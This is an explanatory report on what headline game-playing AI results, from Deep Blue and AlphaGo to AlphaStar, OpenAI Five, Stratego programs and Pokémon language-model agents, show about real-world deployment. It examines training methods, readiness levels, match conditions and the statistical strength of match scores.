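# What game-playing results show about whether AI can be deployed in the real world

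## Game milestones and what deployment means

Game-playing programs are among the oldest products of artificial intelligence (AI) research. According to *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), the first classic game a computer mastered was noughts and crosses, in 1952. Draughts followed in 1994 and chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Since then, programs have beaten leading players at Go, poker, Stratego and several video games, and in 2026 a robot beat professionals at table tennis. A headline game result is a publicised win of this kind, over strong human players or the best earlier programs.

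People who run factories, hospitals or airlines may see game-playing results presented as evidence that AI is ready for deployment, meaning routine use in operations with real consequences, outside a trial or demonstration. To weigh that evidence, they need to know something about how the programs learn and the stages between a working program and routine use.

### How AlphaGo learned and chose a move

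In Go, two players take turns placing black or white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to capture the opponent's stones or surround empty space. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical position and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences, too many for any computer to try. The same calculation for chess, with 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, gives about 10¹²³.

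Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, got round this. It used a policy, the learned rule that turns what a system observes into its next action, and a value function, which estimates who will win from a given position. The policy narrows the search to a few promising moves at each turn. The value function shortens the search by letting the program judge a position halfway through a game instead of playing on to the end. Both were neural networks, large mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers, or weights, that are set during training.

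The team first trained a policy network to predict human experts' moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. On positions outside the training set, it picked the expert's move 57.0% of the time, compared with a previous best of 44.4%. The team also made a much simpler "rollout" policy, which matched the experts only 24.2% of the time but chose a move in just two microseconds.

Then came reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to obtain as much of a numerical reward as possible. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a won game, −1 for a lost one, and zero at every move before the end. The opponents came from self-play: the network played against copies of itself, in this case earlier versions that the team drew at random from a pool, so that it would not adapt too closely to its latest self. After a game, the training procedure went back over the moves and changed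 the weights in proportion to

z × ∂log p(a|s) / ∂ρ

where p(a|s) is the probability that the policy gave to move a in position s, ρ stands for the weights, and z is the result of the game for the player who made the move. When z is +1, the update makes each of the winner's moves more likely in future; when z is −1, it makes the loser's moves less likely. Nothing in the formula picks out the move that decided the game. Good moves gain ground only because they turn up in won games more often than bad moves do, and so the method needs a great many games. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the imitation-trained version. It also won 85% against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead at all.

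The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised them, because successive positions differ by a single stone but share one final result. Its error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team solved this by having the policy network play 30 million separate games against itself and training the value network on one position from each. The error was then almost the same on training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

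During a match, AlphaGo combined these parts in a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and the replies to them. The search makes many passes down the tree from the current position, always taking the move with the highest value of Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier passes through that move, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the move's probability from the policy network and N is the number of earlier visits to it. For a move with P = 0.4, P/(1 + N) falls from 0.4 before any visits to 0.04 after nine. The search therefore follows the policy network's suggestions early on and later depends more on the results of earlier passes.

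AlphaGo scored each position at the edge of the search tree in two ways: the value network estimated the outcome, and the rollout policy quickly played the game to the end. AlphaGo averaged the two scores, used the result to update every move along the path, and began another pass. When the search ended, it played the move it had visited most often. The imitation-trained policy guided this search better than the stronger self-play policy. The team thought this was probably because human players consider a more varied set of promising moves.

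Both the training and the search need a simulator, software that computes what would happen after each action, so that a system can practise without the real thing. In Go, the rules can serve as the simulator because a position and a move fully determine the next position. AlphaGo used the rules to play millions of practice games and to compute possible continuations during each match.

Later programs changed parts of this scheme. AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, learned from self-play alone, without human games. Stratego, a board wargame in which players hide the identity of their pieces, has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, far too many for the search methods of the time. In *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) therefore left search out, and their program, DeepNash, reached the level of human experts through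 self-play. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) brought search back. Their program, Ataraxos, uses an extra network to estimate what the hidden pieces are likely to be, then draws several plausible arrangements and tries out candidate moves against each.

### Why researchers chose games

Silver and Hassabis called games "the perfect platform for developing and testing AI algorithms quickly and efficiently", and much of the attraction is that practice is fast and cheap. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) describe a simulator they built for the online strategy game Generals.io. It runs at over 40 million frames per second on one graphics processor, and their program reached superhuman play after seven days of training on four such processors. Training has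 also become cheaper. According to Sokota and colleagues, earlier industrial work on Stratego took dozens of researchers and millions of dollars' worth of computation, while Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train.

Robots usually can't be trained the way game-playing systems are. In their survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues (2024) point out that trial and error on physical machines is often slow or unsafe, and that simulations usually can't copy the real world exactly.

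A game also produces a score that nobody has to interpret. DeepMind could measure AlphaGo's strength by counting its wins against other programs, and the single-machine version won 494 of 495 games. Because that left little to measure, the team gave the opponents four free moves at the start, and AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, one of the strongest commercial programs. Results like these are used to calculate Elo ratings, a scale of playing strength on which a 230-point lead corresponds to a 79% chance of winning.

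Popular games also have champions, rankings and long records of play, so researchers can compare a program with human experts and the public can understand the result. Ataraxos defeated Pim Niemeijer, who had won four Stratego world championships and spent more than 600 weeks at the top of the rankings. Beating a professional at Go carried particular weight because specialists had expected it to take computers at least another decade.

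### Milestones from 1997 to 2026

Deep Blue searched very large numbers of chess positions and scored them with a hand-written evaluation function, rather than learning chess the way AlphaGo learned Go. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, traces the development from Deep Blue to AlphaGo and lists poker and the video game StarCraft among the other games in which self-play brought breakthroughs. An OpenAI program beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five (lolnow.gg, *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"*, 2025). The Decoder reported DeepNash's record in online games against people in *Deepmind's new game AI is set to be a game changer*.

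Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, had lost both its matches against professionals by April 2025, according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*. It later won matches, and Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the scores. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo after receiving a two-stone head start, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

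| Year | Game and program | Opponent | Score, program first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess, Deep Blue | Garry Kasparov, world champion | Won the match | Plaat |
| 2015 | Go, AlphaGo | Fan Hui, European champion | 5–0 | Silver and colleagues |
| 2016 | Go, AlphaGo | Lee Sedol | 4–1 | Plaat |
| 2017 | Go, AlphaGo | Ke Jie | 3–0 | 观察者网 |
| 2019 | Dota 2, OpenAI's program | OG, world champions | 2–0 | lolnow.gg |
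| 2022 | Stratego, DeepNash | Human players online | 42 wins in 50 games | The Decoder |
| 2025 | Stratego, Ataraxos | Pim Niemeijer | 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws | Sokota and colleagues |
| 2026 | Table tennis, Ace | Eight professionals | Won matches against seven | Sony AI |
| 2026 | Generals.io, program by Straka and colleagues | The two strongest human players | 189–67 and 32–18 | Straka and colleagues |
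| 2026 | Go, KataGo | Shin Jinseo, with two-stone head start | 1–2 | 观察者网 |

### Deployment and the levels of real-world success

Researchers often use "deployment" loosely, for any use of a trained policy outside training. Straka and colleagues, for instance, write of a two-month deployment on the public ranking ladder of Generals.io, where their program came first in all ten weekly standings. Nobody's livelihood or safety depended on those games. Deployment in the stricter sense begins when an organisation relies on a system in its ordinary work and bears the consequences of the system's errors. Even a successful pilot project does not meet that standard.

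Many systems are past a first simulation but not yet in routine use. Tang and colleagues proposed a scale for classifying them in a survey, drawing on the levels of automated driving and on technology readiness levels, a common measure of how mature a technology is. The scale has six levels of real-world success, based on where researchers have shown that a method works. The examples at levels 2 to 4 below come from the survey, but its text does not grade them; they were matched to the definitions for this report.

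| Level | Where the method has worked | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simulation only | A program that finds its way through simulated homes and has never run on a robot |
| 1 | Limited laboratory conditions | Most four-legged robots that keep learning from their own real-world trials |
| 2 | Diverse laboratory conditions | A robot hand that rotates objects of many shapes |
| 3 | Confined real-world operation | A cruise-control policy on 100 vehicles in a field test to smooth traffic |
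| 4 | Diverse, representative real-world operation | A robot with wheeled legs that travels kilometres through a city, past moving obstacles |
| 5 | Commercial products | Walking control in four-legged robots from ANYbotics, Swiss-Mile and Boston Dynamics |

Level 5 comes closest to deployment, although a product on sale still has to be used routinely by customers to count as deployed. The scale doesn't account for difficulty, so an easy task in a commercial product ranks above a very hard one in a laboratory. Tang and colleagues also concede that the grading can be subjective. They could grade only from the experiments each paper reported, and many papers described a single real-world trial.

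A win at Go, Stratego or Dota 2 counts as level 0 for every physical task. A level applies to a method on a particular problem, and a method reaches level 1 only when someone tries it on real equipment that performs the task. AlphaGo never had such a trial. It received the position as data and returned a point on the grid. In Seoul in 2016, Aja Huang, a member of the DeepMind team, placed its stones on the board.

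Stronger play does not raise the level of deployment. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in 2015 had an Elo rating of 3,144, and AlphaGo Zero had 5,185 two years later. With a gap that wide, the weaker program would almost never win a game, but neither program had ever moved a physical object.

A result in a physical sport can move a system past level 0, but only for that sport. A robot that returns real balls has left level 0 for table tennis, and a drone that flies a real course has left it for drone racing. Both stay at level 0 for packing boxes or inspecting pipes until someone tries the method on real boxes or pipes.

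## How game victories have been read as signs of readiness

People who cite a headline game result as evidence that AI is ready for real work may be making any of three claims. The system claim is that the trained program itself could do a real job. The method claim is that the same way of training would also work for a real job. The pace claim is that the win shows the whole field is moving fast enough for deployment to be near. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one can be worthless for the others.

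A firm that sells scheduling software to factories might mention in its brochure that an AI won at StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. If the firm means that the StarCraft program could run a factory, it needs results from that program working with real orders and machines. If it means that its own scheduler was trained in the same way, the buyer should ask how well the scheduler performs and what the firm used as a simulator and a reward. If it only means that AI is advancing so fast that factories will soon have such software, it needs a record of many results over several years, with the time each took to reach routine use.

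### The trained program

DeepMind has generally not made the system claim for its game-playing programs. Audiences are more likely to make it, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has tried to explain why. *Mistaking Performance For Competence* (Brooks, 2015) distinguishes what a machine does in a demonstration from the wider ability that a person doing the same thing would have. Chess programs outperformed every human, he wrote, but had nowhere near human competence at chess. A good human player can explain why a type of move is strong and teach it to someone else, whereas a learner could only practice against the programs of that time and had to work out the lessons alone.

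Brooks returned to the argument in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017), and later quoted the passage in *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*. When people hear that a machine has performed some task, they credit it with the general competence that a person who can do that task usually has. The inference is fairly safe when applied to humans. Someone who plays Go at championship level can also learn a variant of the game, explain a mistake and carry on if the board is an unusual size. A program may reach the same level of play by a different method and have none of those other abilities.

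In *Machine Learning Explained*, Brooks recounts visiting DeepMind in June 2017 and asking staff how AlphaGo would have done if the organisers had switched to a 29 by 29 board on the day of the match. Brooks thought the human champions would have adapted. The staff laughed and told him that even an 18 by 18 board would have been too much for the program. This is an anecdote from unnamed staff, not a published test, but they were well placed to know.

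In the same essay, Brooks examines a learning machine small enough to understand completely. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie described MENACE, a set of 304 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box stood for one board position and held beads of a different colour for each possible move. An operator drew a bead at random to choose the move, added beads of that colour after a win or a draw, and took the bead away after a loss.

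Brooks simulated MENACE for 4,000 games at a time against different opponents. After training against a perfect player, it drew every game with that player but won only 38% of its games against an opponent who moved at random a quarter of the time. When Brooks trained it against that weaker opponent instead, it won 56%. The perfect player never lost, so training against it gave MENACE no wins to learn from. MENACE also had no concept of three in a row, so what it learned about completing a diagonal didn't help it complete a row. AlphaGo's neural networks generalize from one position to another far better than MENACE's separate matchboxes can, so the simulation doesn't measure how narrow AlphaGo was. But it shows that a system can play perfectly against the opponent it trained with and still lack an understanding that observers would assume it had.

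In 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, could beat 99.8% of human players. Because StarCraft II is a strategy game about armies, the result could suggest military uses. David Silver, who worked on both AlphaGo and AlphaStar, said that AlphaStar had no immediate, direct military application because the game's science-fiction elements made it too different from real fighting (Kahn, 2019, *Artificial Intelligence Can Now Beat Nearly Everyone at Video Game Starcraft 2*). He added that company policy was never to help develop such applications. In making the point about science fiction, Silver rejected the system claim. The policy reflects what DeepMind was willing to do, so it isn't evidence either way about what the technology could do.

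AlphaStar was narrow even within its own game, because DeepMind trained separate agents for each of StarCraft's three races. According to a 2022 VentureBeat article that drew on an interview with Luca Weihs of the Allen Institute for AI, a model that plays StarCraft II at expert level cannot play a similar game competently, and it plays worse after slight changes to StarCraft itself.

### The way of training

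DeepMind has based its case mainly on its programs' methods. In January 2016, before the match with Lee Sedol, Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo used general-purpose learning techniques instead of hand-crafted rules. They hoped to extend these techniques "one day" to problems such as modelling the climate and analysing complex diseases. The company repeated the idea when it presented AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, calling the program a step towards algorithms that could help design drugs, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind's Go-Playing AI Doesn't Need Human Help To Beat Us Anymore*.

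A successor, AlphaZero, provided better evidence. It learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone and beat the best specialised programs at all three, so the method was clearly not tied to Go. Still, all three are two-player board games in which both players can see every piece.

StarCraft II extended the evidence to a game with hidden information and no turns. Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, said that many real-world problems also require complex predictions over long sequences of data. Kahn mentions drug research, weather forecasting and factory management as possible applications. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist who was not involved, said the game was a more demanding test than earlier ones because it combined difficulties that AI researchers had usually built software to handle one at a time, such as deciding under uncertainty, gathering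 information or modelling an opponent. People also have to handle these difficulties together in ordinary life.

On the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, Demis Hassabis, wrote in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that he knew from the moment AlphaGo won that "the technology was ready to be applied to our real goal", which was to speed up scientific discovery. He reasons that many scientific problems, like Go, involve finding a good answer among too many candidates to check. As results he cites the protein-structure program AlphaFold, AI-written mathematical proofs and new algorithms, though he calls the proof-writing program AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design.

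The essay states a company's position, and Hassabis wrote it knowing which projects had succeeded. In January 2016 he and Silver had expressed only a hope; he later dated his certainty to less than two months after that. The essay lists successes and no failed attempts, so readers cannot tell from it how often the method transfers. "Ready" here means only that researchers could start using the technology on scientific problems, and AlphaFold 2 arrived four years later. Hassabis does not say that AlphaGo was ready for a hospital or a factory, and he describes even DeepMind's later scientific models as "highly specialized".

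Chinese military writers applied the method claim to war. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) has traditionally learned from other countries' wars, but a game shaped its thinking about AI, according to *AlphaGo and Beyond* (2017) by Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Lee Sedol's defeat led to high-level seminars, and PLA strategists concluded that AI could manage analysis and planning comparable to what warfare requires. One Chinese commentary, quoted in Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), likened the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander planning strategies. The comparison has some force, because a commander also has to choose among more courses of action than anyone can examine, against an opponent who responds, and AlphaGo had found moves that experts had not considered.

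The strategists were thinking of future systems, especially ones to advise commanders. They closely studied Deep Green, an American research programme of the mid-2000s that aimed to generate and compare courses of action during a battle. But the comparison with Go is limited, because AlphaGo had millions of practice games, while the PLA, as Kania points out, lacks combat experience and might struggle to collect the training data it would need on its own and its adversaries' forces. Some Chinese authors also warned that AI was not "all powerful" and that the military should choose applications to suit its actual needs. Kania stresses that the PLA had no formal AI strategy at the time and that opinions within it probably differed.

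In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, because games are so unusual. Chelsea Finn, who trained robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the famous results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. A robot arm can learn some basic physics in simulation, but simulators miss the details of touch, so it needs real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Goals are also harder to specify outside games. A self-driving car, for example, has to balance punctuality against the law and human life.

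These objections are about the conditions under which the method works, and the article also describes a problem that might meet them, protein folding. Chemists know the rules of folding well enough to calculate particular cases, but a protein has too many possible shapes to search them all. DeepMind had already suggested that its techniques might help. Its success with AlphaFold 2 in 2020 supports the claim about the method only to the extent that AlphaFold used AlphaGo's methods.

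### The speed of the field

The claim that AI was progressing faster than expected appeared as soon as DeepMind announced its first win over a professional Go player. Hassabis told reporters that the result was "five to 10 years ahead of what people were expecting", according to Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*. Beating a forecast is relevant evidence, but the forecast may have been poor. The Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, written before the Lee Sedol match, compared the win with the history of computer Go and with AI progress in general. It called the win impressive but said that this context should make it seem at least slightly less sudden and significant.

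StarCraft II is a second case. In February 2018, Quanta Magazine described it as a game that AI still could not win against top players. AlphaStar's results came 20 months later, although Vinyals estimated that between 50 and 100 people could still beat the program. Progress in games was fast, but neither result shows how long a factory or a hospital would take to adopt anything based on it.

A game's difficulty for humans also doesn't show how much a win means. Noam Brown, who helped create the poker program Libratus, gave VentureBeat the example of the shooting game Counter-Strike. Simple bots have long beaten people at it because quick reflexes and accurate aim are enough, although its teamwork, long-term planning and hidden opponents make it sound very hard for a computer. By his reasoning, a win is a sign of progress only when the game requires something that had been difficult for machines.

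In China, the claim about the pace of AI progress became a matter of national standing. Hsu (2020) recounts in *AI and Play, Part 2* that the AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories a "Sputnik moment" for East Asia, after the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into spending heavily on science and space. Johnson (2018), in *China and the US are Racing to Develop AI Weapons*, applied the phrase to AlphaGo's 2017 defeat of Ke Jie. Two months after that match, the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, with a domestic industry worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

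An analysis from the Hoover Institution attributes China's strong state support for AI partly to worry about the Western lead that AlphaGo seemed to reveal. AlphaGo cannot be the whole explanation, because the government had already put robotics and intelligent manufacturing into its Made in China 2025 plan in May 2015, months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. The Sputnik comparison is a reasonable account of how governments react, and their spending may speed up later progress. But China's investment is no evidence of how close AI was to deployment when AlphaGo won, just as Sputnik did not show that space travel was ready for routine use.

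Lee Sedol now takes AlphaGo as a sign of rapid change. In a comment that accompanies Hassabis's essay, he says the match proved that the AI era was "a reality arriving on our doorstep". He gives no date or measure for checking this claim. Brooks argues that a technology takes decades to spread widely enough to reshape the world's economy. Deployment in a single warehouse or clinic requires much less, so some uses could come far sooner even if Brooks is right.

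### Real and apparent disagreements

Brooks and Hassabis are mostly discussing different things when they talk about AlphaGo, so their points can both be true even though they seem opposed. The story about the 18 by 18 board concerns a program that has finished training, while AlphaZero's record concerns what happens when developers train the same algorithm again on a new game. A buyer needs to know whether they are being offered a finished program or a method that will need fresh training on their own problem.

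Brooks and Hassabis do conflict on language models. Brooks's argument is a good reason not to infer competence from a single performance, but it cannot show that the competence is absent. Yet *Three Laws* states that large language models cannot reason at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with Hassabis's report that a version of Google's Gemini model reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants have to write proofs.

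Silver's view is also compatible with that of the PLA strategists, because he was talking about AlphaStar as it stood and they were thinking of command systems that someone might later build with AlphaGo's methods. The real challenge to the strategists comes from Brown, who told Quanta Magazine that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information. A commander cannot see every enemy unit the way a Go player sees every stone, so AlphaGo's win did not test one of the main difficulties of the job the strategists had in mind.

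Domingos and Hassabis also really disagree, since both are talking about the method, but they disagree about less than it seems. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes Hassabis as saying in December 2018 that board games are "quite easy in some ways" because the rules specify exactly how one state leads to the next, and that the real world is much trickier. Finn had made nearly the same point. Domingos and Hassabis still disagree about how many valuable problems researchers can put into a form that a computer can simulate and score, and only attempts at particular problems, including failed ones, can settle that.

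## Checking what a match tested

A game result supports a claim about deployment only if the match tested something the real job requires. To judge this, a reader needs to know which rules the organisers removed, what the program could see and how fast it could act, as well as who the opponents were, how many games they played and whether they had a chance to study the program. News reports often leave these conditions out. AlphaStar is a useful first case because DeepMind tested it under two very different sets of conditions within a year.

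### AlphaStar's ten wins

In December 2018 AlphaStar won all five of its StarCraft II games against Dario Wünsch (TLO), a professional, and then all five against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced the results the following month, describes the matches as played "under professional match conditions" and without game restrictions.

The matches used the normal rules, but they tested only a small part of the game. The program had learned to play only Protoss, one of the game's three races, and it played only against Protoss on a single map. MaNa's five losses are stronger evidence than TLO's because MaNa specialises in Protoss, while TLO normally plays Zerg.

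AlphaStar also saw more of the game at once than a human player, who has to move a camera to see different parts of the map. It received a list of every visible unit on the whole map, with each unit's position and condition, and gave orders by coordinates instead of with a mouse.

AlphaStar was a group of separately trained agents, and each game used a different one, so neither professional could get to know his opponent. The ten wins don't show how any single agent would have done against a player who had already faced it several times.

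### Whether speed decided the games

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. DeepMind reported an average of about 280 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that the program had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days after the announcement, the company added that TLO's use of rapid-fire keys had inflated his figure and that AlphaStar's bursts were sometimes faster than either player's.

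Korzekwa (2019) examined those bursts in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, an analysis for the research group AI Impacts. In the second game between AlphaStar and the human player MaNa, MaNa had the higher five-second peak, at 615 actions per minute to AlphaStar's 495. But he reached it early on by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which had little effect on the game, while AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the result.

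Korzekwa then compared the MaNa games with 15 replays of professionals playing each other. The professionals often reached 550 to 600 actions per minute outside combat. While fighting, they usually peaked at 200 to 350, and he found no clear case above about 450. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, it peaked at nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. He concluded that its speed advantage was large enough to have substantially influenced the match.

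He was less sure that speed was the main reason AlphaStar won, because he had judged by eye which moments counted as combat and was not an expert player. He also expected such comparisons to be harder outside games, where no replay file records every action and people may not agree on how to measure success.

A factory may need a machine that reacts faster than a person, so superhuman speed isn't necessarily a flaw to a buyer. But a win that depended on fast, precise control is weak evidence that the same methods can plan production.

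### The loss in January and the later test

DeepMind also trained a version that had to move a camera as people do. On the company's internal leaderboard, where agents played other agents, a camera version was almost as strong as one that saw the whole map. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version in a live match on 24 January 2019, using harassment tactics that the agent handled badly.

Korzekwa considered three explanations for the loss. The prototype may have struggled with the camera, it may have needed more than its seven days of training, or all the agents may have had weaknesses that MaNa had only now found. He favoured the first two. The prototype seemed worse at handling events on opposite sides of the map, and agents with similarly short training had lost 94% of their practice games to the ones that beat MaNa in December. He could not rule out the third, because nobody outside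 DeepMind knew whether the December agents had met such tactics in training.

DeepMind changed the conditions before the next test. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes a program that played all three races, used a camera view and could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. That is 264 a minute, but the game's own counter can record one of these actions as up to three, so the limit can't be compared directly with a human player's rate. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that limits over longer periods also kept the average reasonable.

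TLO helped set the limits and called the result "very fair", but he was also a co-author of the paper, so his approval was not independent. Korzekwa's evidence is more useful. He looked at replays from players who believed they had met AlphaStar online and found peaks of no more than 380 actions per minute, none of them during combat.

The program played on Battle.net, the game's official online service, against people who had agreed to take part but did not know when they were facing it. The final version reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server. It played on four of the seven maps then in use, because the game's publisher had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and DeepMind chose not to retrain.

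Anonymity made the ranking fairer, since opponents played as they would against a person, but it also stopped them from studying AlphaStar. DeepMind halted an earlier round after 50 games because AlphaStar was no longer anonymous, and used several accounts in the final round partly to avoid recognition. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar in repeated games.

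There were signs that human players might have learned to beat AlphaStar through repeated play. In the online replays, Korzekwa saw the suspected AlphaStar accounts trap themselves inside their own bases and persist with failing tactics. MaNa said in DeepMind's October *AlphaStar* post (2019) that he could still spot some weaknesses. Ars Technica's *Figuring out why AIs get flummoxed by some games* (2026) reports that people have found ways to play Go that easily beat a strong program but would lose to a relative newcomer. People can normally probe a deployed system repeatedly too. A fraudster, for example, can test a bank's software many times and keep whatever works.

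### OpenAI Five's restricted game and public trial

In Dota 2, each player controls one character, called a hero. When OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions, OG, both teams had to choose from 17 heroes instead of the usual 117 (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million match-ups between two teams of five, and 117 allow about 22 quadrillion. Professionals spend years learning how heroes work together and against each other, and the match tested only a small part of that knowledge.

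OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control more than one unit at a time. Hand-written scripts, not the trained policy, chose the order in which heroes bought items and controlled the courier that delivers them. At every step, the program received about 16,000 values describing the game, while a person has to click around the map to find the same information. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, but OpenAI had no reliable figure for Dota professionals.

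Berner and colleagues recognised that one match against champions could not show how the program would handle unusual play, so OpenAI opened it to the public for four days. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%) against 3,193 teams.

OpenAI's 99.4% win rate includes 3,140 wins in games that players abandoned, some as soon as the heroes had been chosen. Most of those players were probably losing, but leaving out all the abandoned games reduces the win rate to 99.0%. The paper also describes the result in one place as defeating 99.4% of human players, but the figure is a percentage of games.

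The 42 losses came from 29 teams, so at least one team beat the program more than once. An average over thousands of teams is weak evidence of the program's chances against a team that has found a winning approach. Someone considering a system that people will have reason to defeat should ask for its results against the most successful opponents as well as its overall win rate.

### A match that let the opponent prepare

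The Stratego match between Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer avoided several of these problems. Sokota and colleagues used the full game, on the main website for online competition, with the site's default time limits. Niemeijer played 20 games over three weeks and had time to prepare between games. The team told him that the program would not adapt to his play, and paid him $1,000 plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

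A program with an exploitable habit would have been vulnerable in such a match. The three-time world champion Vincent de Boer considered the arrangement a large handicap for Ataraxos. But the program had some protection because it chose its starting positions and moves partly at random, so Niemeijer could not simply repeat a winning game.

The team also let people at the 2025 Stratego World Championship play against Ataraxos, and it won 38 of 40 games. This helps rule out the possibility that Niemeijer happened to be unusually weak against its style. Still, he had only three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, and he worked alone.

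The choice of opponent matters as much as the score. Gizmodo's *DeepMind's New AI Uses Game Theory to Trounce Humans in 'Stratego'* reported that DeepNash, the earlier program, had an 84% win rate against "top human players". Ataraxos scored 85%, counting draws as half a win. These similar figures understate the progress, because DeepNash played people it met online while Ataraxos played a world champion. Sokota and colleagues say that the best humans were still ahead of AI after DeepNash.

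### Language models and the software around them

AlphaStar and Ataraxos were trained for their games, while a general-purpose language model that plays a game can also write reports or answer customers. Its game results may be better evidence for deployment for that reason, but the model usually plays with outside help, so the results may not show what it can do by itself.

In a Pokémon battle, two players each command a team of creatures and decide every turn whether to attack or swap creatures. In *PokéLLMon*, Hu, Huang and Liu (2024) connected a language model to an online battle platform through software that fed the results of earlier turns back to the model, looked up facts about the game that the model might otherwise get wrong, and made the model's choices more consistent. Without the software's consistency step, the model tended to swap creatures repeatedly when facing a strong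 opponent.

The system won 49% of its ranked online games, which Hu and colleagues called human parity. But *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* (2025) points out that the platform matches players of similar strength, so anyone who isn't far below human level will win about half the time. A beginner-level program and an expert-level one could both score 49%, against very different opponents. A rating would distinguish them, but Hu and colleagues did not report one.

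A later system, PokéChamp, added software that looks several moves ahead, estimates what the opponent will do and calculates how much damage each attack would cause. It won 76% of its games against PokéLLMon. Those games compared two complete systems, so they would isolate the effect of the software only if both systems used the same language model. *PokéChamp* (2025) also urges researchers to test their programs against each other to avoid swamping human players online, but a win rate against other programs doesn't show how a system compares with people.

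*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) divides an agent into three parts that can each contribute to its results: the language model, general software such as file storage and memory management, and software written for one particular environment. A company that moves the agent to a warehouse can keep the first two but will have to replace the third. PokéChamp's damage calculator, for example, has no use in a warehouse.

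The model sometimes contributes more to a result than the software around it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) attributes much recent progress on difficult tasks to that software. But an earlier study by the *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* team found that on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like puzzles, a better model or more reasoning often helped more than changing the software did. Every version in that study kept some software designed for the benchmark, so the study could not show how the model would do without it. A buyer can ask for a test of the same model on the same task with only general-purpose tools.

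### What a score can prove

Even a fair match may be too short to support firm conclusions. If a program has a fixed chance of winning each game and the games are independent, a 95% confidence interval gives the range of win rates reasonably compatible with the score.

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. The lower end of the interval is the win rate, L, at which a program would win at least four games out of five only 2.5% of the time:

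5L⁴(1 − L) + L⁵ = 0.025

This gives L = 28%. The upper end, U, is the win rate at which a program would win four or fewer of five games only 2.5% of the time, so 1 − U⁵ = 0.025 and U = 99.5%. Based on the score alone, AlphaGo could have been anything from the weaker player to an almost unbeatable one. Other evidence that it was stronger includes its later 3–0 win over Ke Jie.

After a 5–0 result, people often want only a minimum for the win rate, L. The whole 5% chance of error can then go at the lower end, and setting L⁵ = 0.05 gives a minimum of 55%.

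| Result | Score | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five against OG | 2–0 | 16% to 100% | 22% |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | 4–1 | 28% to 99.5% | 34% |
| AlphaStar against MaNa, December 2018 | 5–0 | 48% to 100% | 55% |
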